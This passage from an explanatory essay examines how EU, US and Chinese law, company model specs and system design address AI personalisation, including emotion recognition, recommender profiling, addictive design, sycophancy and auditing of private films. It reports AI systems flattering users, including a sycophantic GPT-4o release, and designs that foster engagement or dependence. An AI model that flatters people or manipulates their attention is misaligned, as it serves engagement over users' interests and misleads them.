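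Existing consumer law may protect her better. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has no such threshold, and a practice can be illegal under it if the practice is likely to make an average consumer take a commercial decision she wouldn't otherwise have taken. The AI Act's penalties are heavier, at up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission cites the size of these fines as a reason to interpret the Act's bans narrowly.

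A separate EU regulation sets stricter limits for political advertisers. They can target people online only with data collected from those people and with their explicit consent, and they can't profile people using sensitive data such as religion or health. A campaign therefore couldn't legally buy Ann's viewing history from her streaming service and use it to write her a personal appeal.

### Pulse, face and typed words

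The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments kept this definition.

A service that read Ann's mood from her pulse would probably fit the definition. One that guessed it from the day of the week wouldn't, and one that relied on the content of her messages probably wouldn't either. The law goes by the type of data, not how much it reveals, although the company would learn far more from a message saying that Ann can't stop crying than from her heart rate.

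In schools and workplaces, the Act bans emotion recognition except for medical or safety reasons. A school's tutoring system couldn't watch Maya's face for signs of boredom, but it could probably react to her one-word answers. Elsewhere the Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. The amendments delayed the requirements for companies, such as risk management and human oversight, until 2 December 2027, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

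The Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm COBALT notes. They include telling people when an emotion recognition system is operating on them. Ann's service would therefore have to tell her that it was reading her emotions from her pulse, but not that it had changed the ending as a result.

### The option without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates recommender systems on online platforms. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language the main factors that determine their recommendations and how users can change those factors. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling.

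On a video platform, that version might show the newest or most popular videos. A film generator's equivalent would be a film based only on what Ann typed, which is customisation without personalisation. The Act doesn't clearly require such a version. Its recommender rules apply to platforms that spread users' content to the public, so a service that makes private films probably falls outside them. If Ann posted her film on a large public platform, the rules would cover how the platform recommended it to others, but not how the film was tailored to her.

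Andrew Guess and colleagues tested something similar to this option in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). They moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes didn't measurably change. An unprofiled feed may therefore make a service less absorbing without necessarily improving the content.

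### Newer rules on addictive design and companions

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and add nearly twenty specific duties, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it before it becomes law. This proposal and the KIDS Act, a proposal for children, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, 2026).

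In *Digital Fairness Act*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the proposed EU law of that name would let users switch off addictive features. That might stop the next episode from starting automatically, but it's less clear how it would apply to a cliffhanger, which a service can't remove without changing the story. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues that the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. That is a reasonable worry, because the people who most need an off switch may be the least likely to use it.

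American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also publish a protocol for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

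Legislators dropped an earlier provision against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals. It would have regulated how a chatbot holds people's attention, whereas most of the remaining rules concern warnings and emergencies. The law doesn't cover Ann's film because the film doesn't hold a conversation with her.

China's internet regulator proposed broader rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. Its draft would stop providers from designing services to replace users' social contacts, control their psychology or make them addicted. Providers would also have to look for signs of dependence and intervene, and remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. But to detect emotional dependence, a company has to monitor its users closely, which gives it the information it would need to exploit them.

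### What companies promise

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under it, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest signal of that. In earlier versions, OpenAI explicitly told its models not to flatter users or always agree with them, and to avoid language that could isolate people from others.

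In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that instructs its Claude models not to flatter people or encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's interest. It also treats an attempt to influence someone as suspect if that person would be upset to learn of it. In Ann's case, the test would be roughly whether she would mind being told why her film ended on a cliffhanger.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models may behave differently. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in February 2025, but two months later the company released a flattering update to GPT-4o without testing it for sycophancy. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add such tests.

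Companies differ more over advertising. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise the posts and advertisements they see in most countries, though it said it would exclude topics such as health, religion and politics. OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It promised that the advertisements wouldn't influence answers, that advertisers wouldn't see conversations and that users could turn off personalised advertising. Anthropic said the same month that Claude would remain free of advertisements.

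Keeping advertisements out of an assistant's answers removes the most direct conflict of interest. But a company that sells advertising still earns more when people talk to its assistant for longer, so it still has an incentive to make the assistant flattering or hard to stop using.

### Designs that could help

**Memory that users can inspect and edit.** ChatGPT already lets users read and correct a summary of what it has stored, which helps someone who knows her profile contains a mistake. But in both audits of its older system, ChatGPT had created most memories unprompted, so users would have to check regularly for errors they had no reason to expect. A service could ask before storing anything sensitive and let notes about passing moods expire. The audits examined what the memories contained but didn't test whether editing them improved later answers.

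**A mode without personalisation.** ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have all offered temporary or incognito chats. A chat that adds nothing to memory can still draw on an existing profile, so users need to know whether a private mode stops the system from saving information, using it or both. In *PersistBench*, turning memory off reduced sycophancy but didn't end it, so a mode without personalisation can remove only the sycophancy that comes from the profile.

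**A simple filter could limit when the profile enters the prompt**, leaving out Ann's profile for factual questions and including it when she wants a film. In Meta's SycoDrift test, a profile had less effect when a long technical conversation separated it from the question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest filtering profiles, summarising them differently or leaving them out where the user may need correcting. They tested where the profile appeared but did not test how well such a filter would work.

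A filter also has to keep personal information that is essential to the answer. If Ann asks which painkiller to take, leaving out her allergy would do far more harm than a little flattery.

A company can check whether a model mirrors users' views by asking it the same questions with a conservative's profile, a liberal's profile and no profile. The examples and tone may change, but the facts shouldn't. If the facts changed for 8 of 200 questions, the mirroring rate would be 4%. Researchers already use comparisons like this to measure sycophancy, so the method is practical. It is less useful for advice, where a good answer often depends on who is asking.

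A system can **rank content by goals other than engagement**. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking amplified angry, hostile political posts, and that users didn't prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, but might also have shown people more posts from their own side. Asking Ann whether she was glad she had watched a film could have a similar drawback, since she may be happy never to see anything unfamiliar.

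**Deliberate exposure to common or unfamiliar works.** In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), Ro'ee Levy tested a mild form of such exposure on Facebook. He offered randomly selected users subscriptions to news outlets from the other political side. Those offered them felt somewhat less hostile towards the opposing party, though their political opinions didn't change. This result is more encouraging than that of Bail's Twitter experiment, perhaps because people chose whether to subscribe.

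A film service could offer everyone the same film each Friday and show Ann how many of her friends had watched it. This would give her the popularity signal that private films lack. Levy's experiment can't show whether the idea would work, because it concerned news and political feelings, so researchers would have to test the idea on groups of friends.

### Why telling people may not be enough

Disclosure is the most common remedy in these laws, and it requires little of companies. But people can know that a system is adapting to them without being able to tell what it changed. In Wei and colleagues' *Sensed but Not Told*, participants learned that a chatbot could read signals from their bodies but still couldn't identify how this affected particular replies. The paper also cites a study in which labels on synthetic social media posts changed people's beliefs about AI's involvement but had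 little effect on how much they engaged with the posts.

The European Commission accepts that deceptive techniques may still distort the behaviour of people who have been given a notice. A "made by AI" label would be especially unhelpful to Ann, who already knows her film is AI-made because she ordered it that way.

Wei and colleagues want users to be able to inspect the adaptation and to choose a mode that uses no sensing at all. Ann's service could tell her, "We made the ending gentler because you seemed tired," and offer a button for the original ending, so that she would know what the system had inferred and could overrule it. But she might ignore the message, as people ignore cookie notices, especially if one appeared before every film. It would make sense to save such messages for changes she would probably object to.

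Disclosure can still help even if Ann never reads the explanation, because a journalist or regulator might notice that a service keeps giving tired viewers cliffhangers. That is possible only if someone besides Ann can see what the service gave her.

### Checking works that only one person sees

A regulator can watch a broadcast film once and know what every viewer saw. With private films, it has to take a sample. If a share p of the films is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n films contains at least one is

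1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one film in 10,000 is harmful, the regulator would have to watch about 30,000 films to have a 95% chance of finding a harmful one. At ninety minutes each, that would take 45,000 hours, or more than five years of continuous viewing.

Software could watch the films instead, but it would make mistakes. Suppose it correctly classified 99% of harmful films and 99% of harmless ones. If 100 films in a million were harmful, it would catch 99 of them but also wrongly flag 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the flagged films would be harmful. Some harmful films would also look harmless to anyone who didn't know the viewer. A casino scene might be fine for Ben but harm a man who is trying to stop gambling.

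The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to keep a public archive of their advertisements. Osborne Clarke's *AI-Driven Hyper-Personalisation* (2025) warns that maintaining the archive could become a serious technical challenge once systems generate potentially limitless versions of an ad. Even a complete archive might be of little use to a regulator unless it also recorded why each person received a particular version, and that record could expose private details.

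Auditors could create pairs of test accounts that differ in one respect, such as whether the viewer seems lonely, and make the same requests from both. This would reveal systematic differences in the results without using anyone's private films. But test accounts lack years of viewing history, so the system might treat them differently from real users. Real users could donate their data, as people did for the audit of ChatGPT's memories, though volunteers may not be typical.

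Auditing the system that makes the films may be more practical than auditing the films themselves. An auditor could check which data the system uses, what it is optimised for and which changes it can make. If it is optimised only for viewing time, the auditor has good reason to expect cliffhangers without watching any films. This wouldn't catch every harmful film, but it could identify a common cause of them.

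### Who should set the limits?

Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of rules for personalised language models, in which a lower tier can't override a higher one. At the top, the law forbids some content, such as child abuse material or incitement to genocide. In the middle, companies set their own limits on lawful content that is risky or disputed. One company might allow a model with far-left or far-right views, while another permits only centrist ones. At the bottom, users choose features such as style, reading level and what the model remembers.

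The space left to users is what remains after all the limits apply:

Z = C ∩ L ∩ O

Here C is what the technology can do, L is what the law permits, O is what the company permits, and ∩ means that a feature must belong to all three.

McCormack's story about viewers who cast their former lovers shows how this would work. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, though the ban depends on conditions such as whether the provider had adequate safeguards. That ban belongs in the top tier. A company might also refuse to put a former lover in a romantic comedy, although the law is less clear in that case. The viewer could still choose the genre, the length and an invented cast.

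The proposal is better at limiting what a system makes than how it influences people. Flattery and well-timed cliffhangers are usually lawful, so the proposal leaves them to companies, which may profit from them. The bottom tier also makes most sense when users choose for themselves, because Ann isn't exercising her freedom when a service silently infers that she likes to be flattered.

Some people object that limits on personalisation are paternalistic. Kirk and colleagues note that John Stuart Mill's harm principle could permit people to personalise a model as they wish, as long as they don't harm others. They also list autonomy as a benefit of personalisation, and compare it to letting people decide which offensive but lawful posts they see online. It isn't obvious why a regulator should stop Ann from choosing an assistant that only encourages her, or a thriller that keeps her up until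 two in the morning.

This objection has little force against rules on hidden tailoring, because Ann can't choose something she doesn't know about. It is also weaker for children, whose freedom Mill didn't defend in the same way. It is strongest against forcing unfamiliar works on people. An adult who has chosen a comedy after a bad day shouldn't have to watch a documentary because it would be good for her, though a service can reasonably suggest one.

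Ann could also set limits for herself. At seven in the evening, she might tell the service to stop at eleven, then at five to eleven ask it to continue. The limit is useless if the service always obeys her latest instruction, but if it refuses, it enforces her own rule against what she wants at that moment, much as with Alice and the burger. A reasonable compromise would be to let her change the limit at any time, but have the change take effect the next day.
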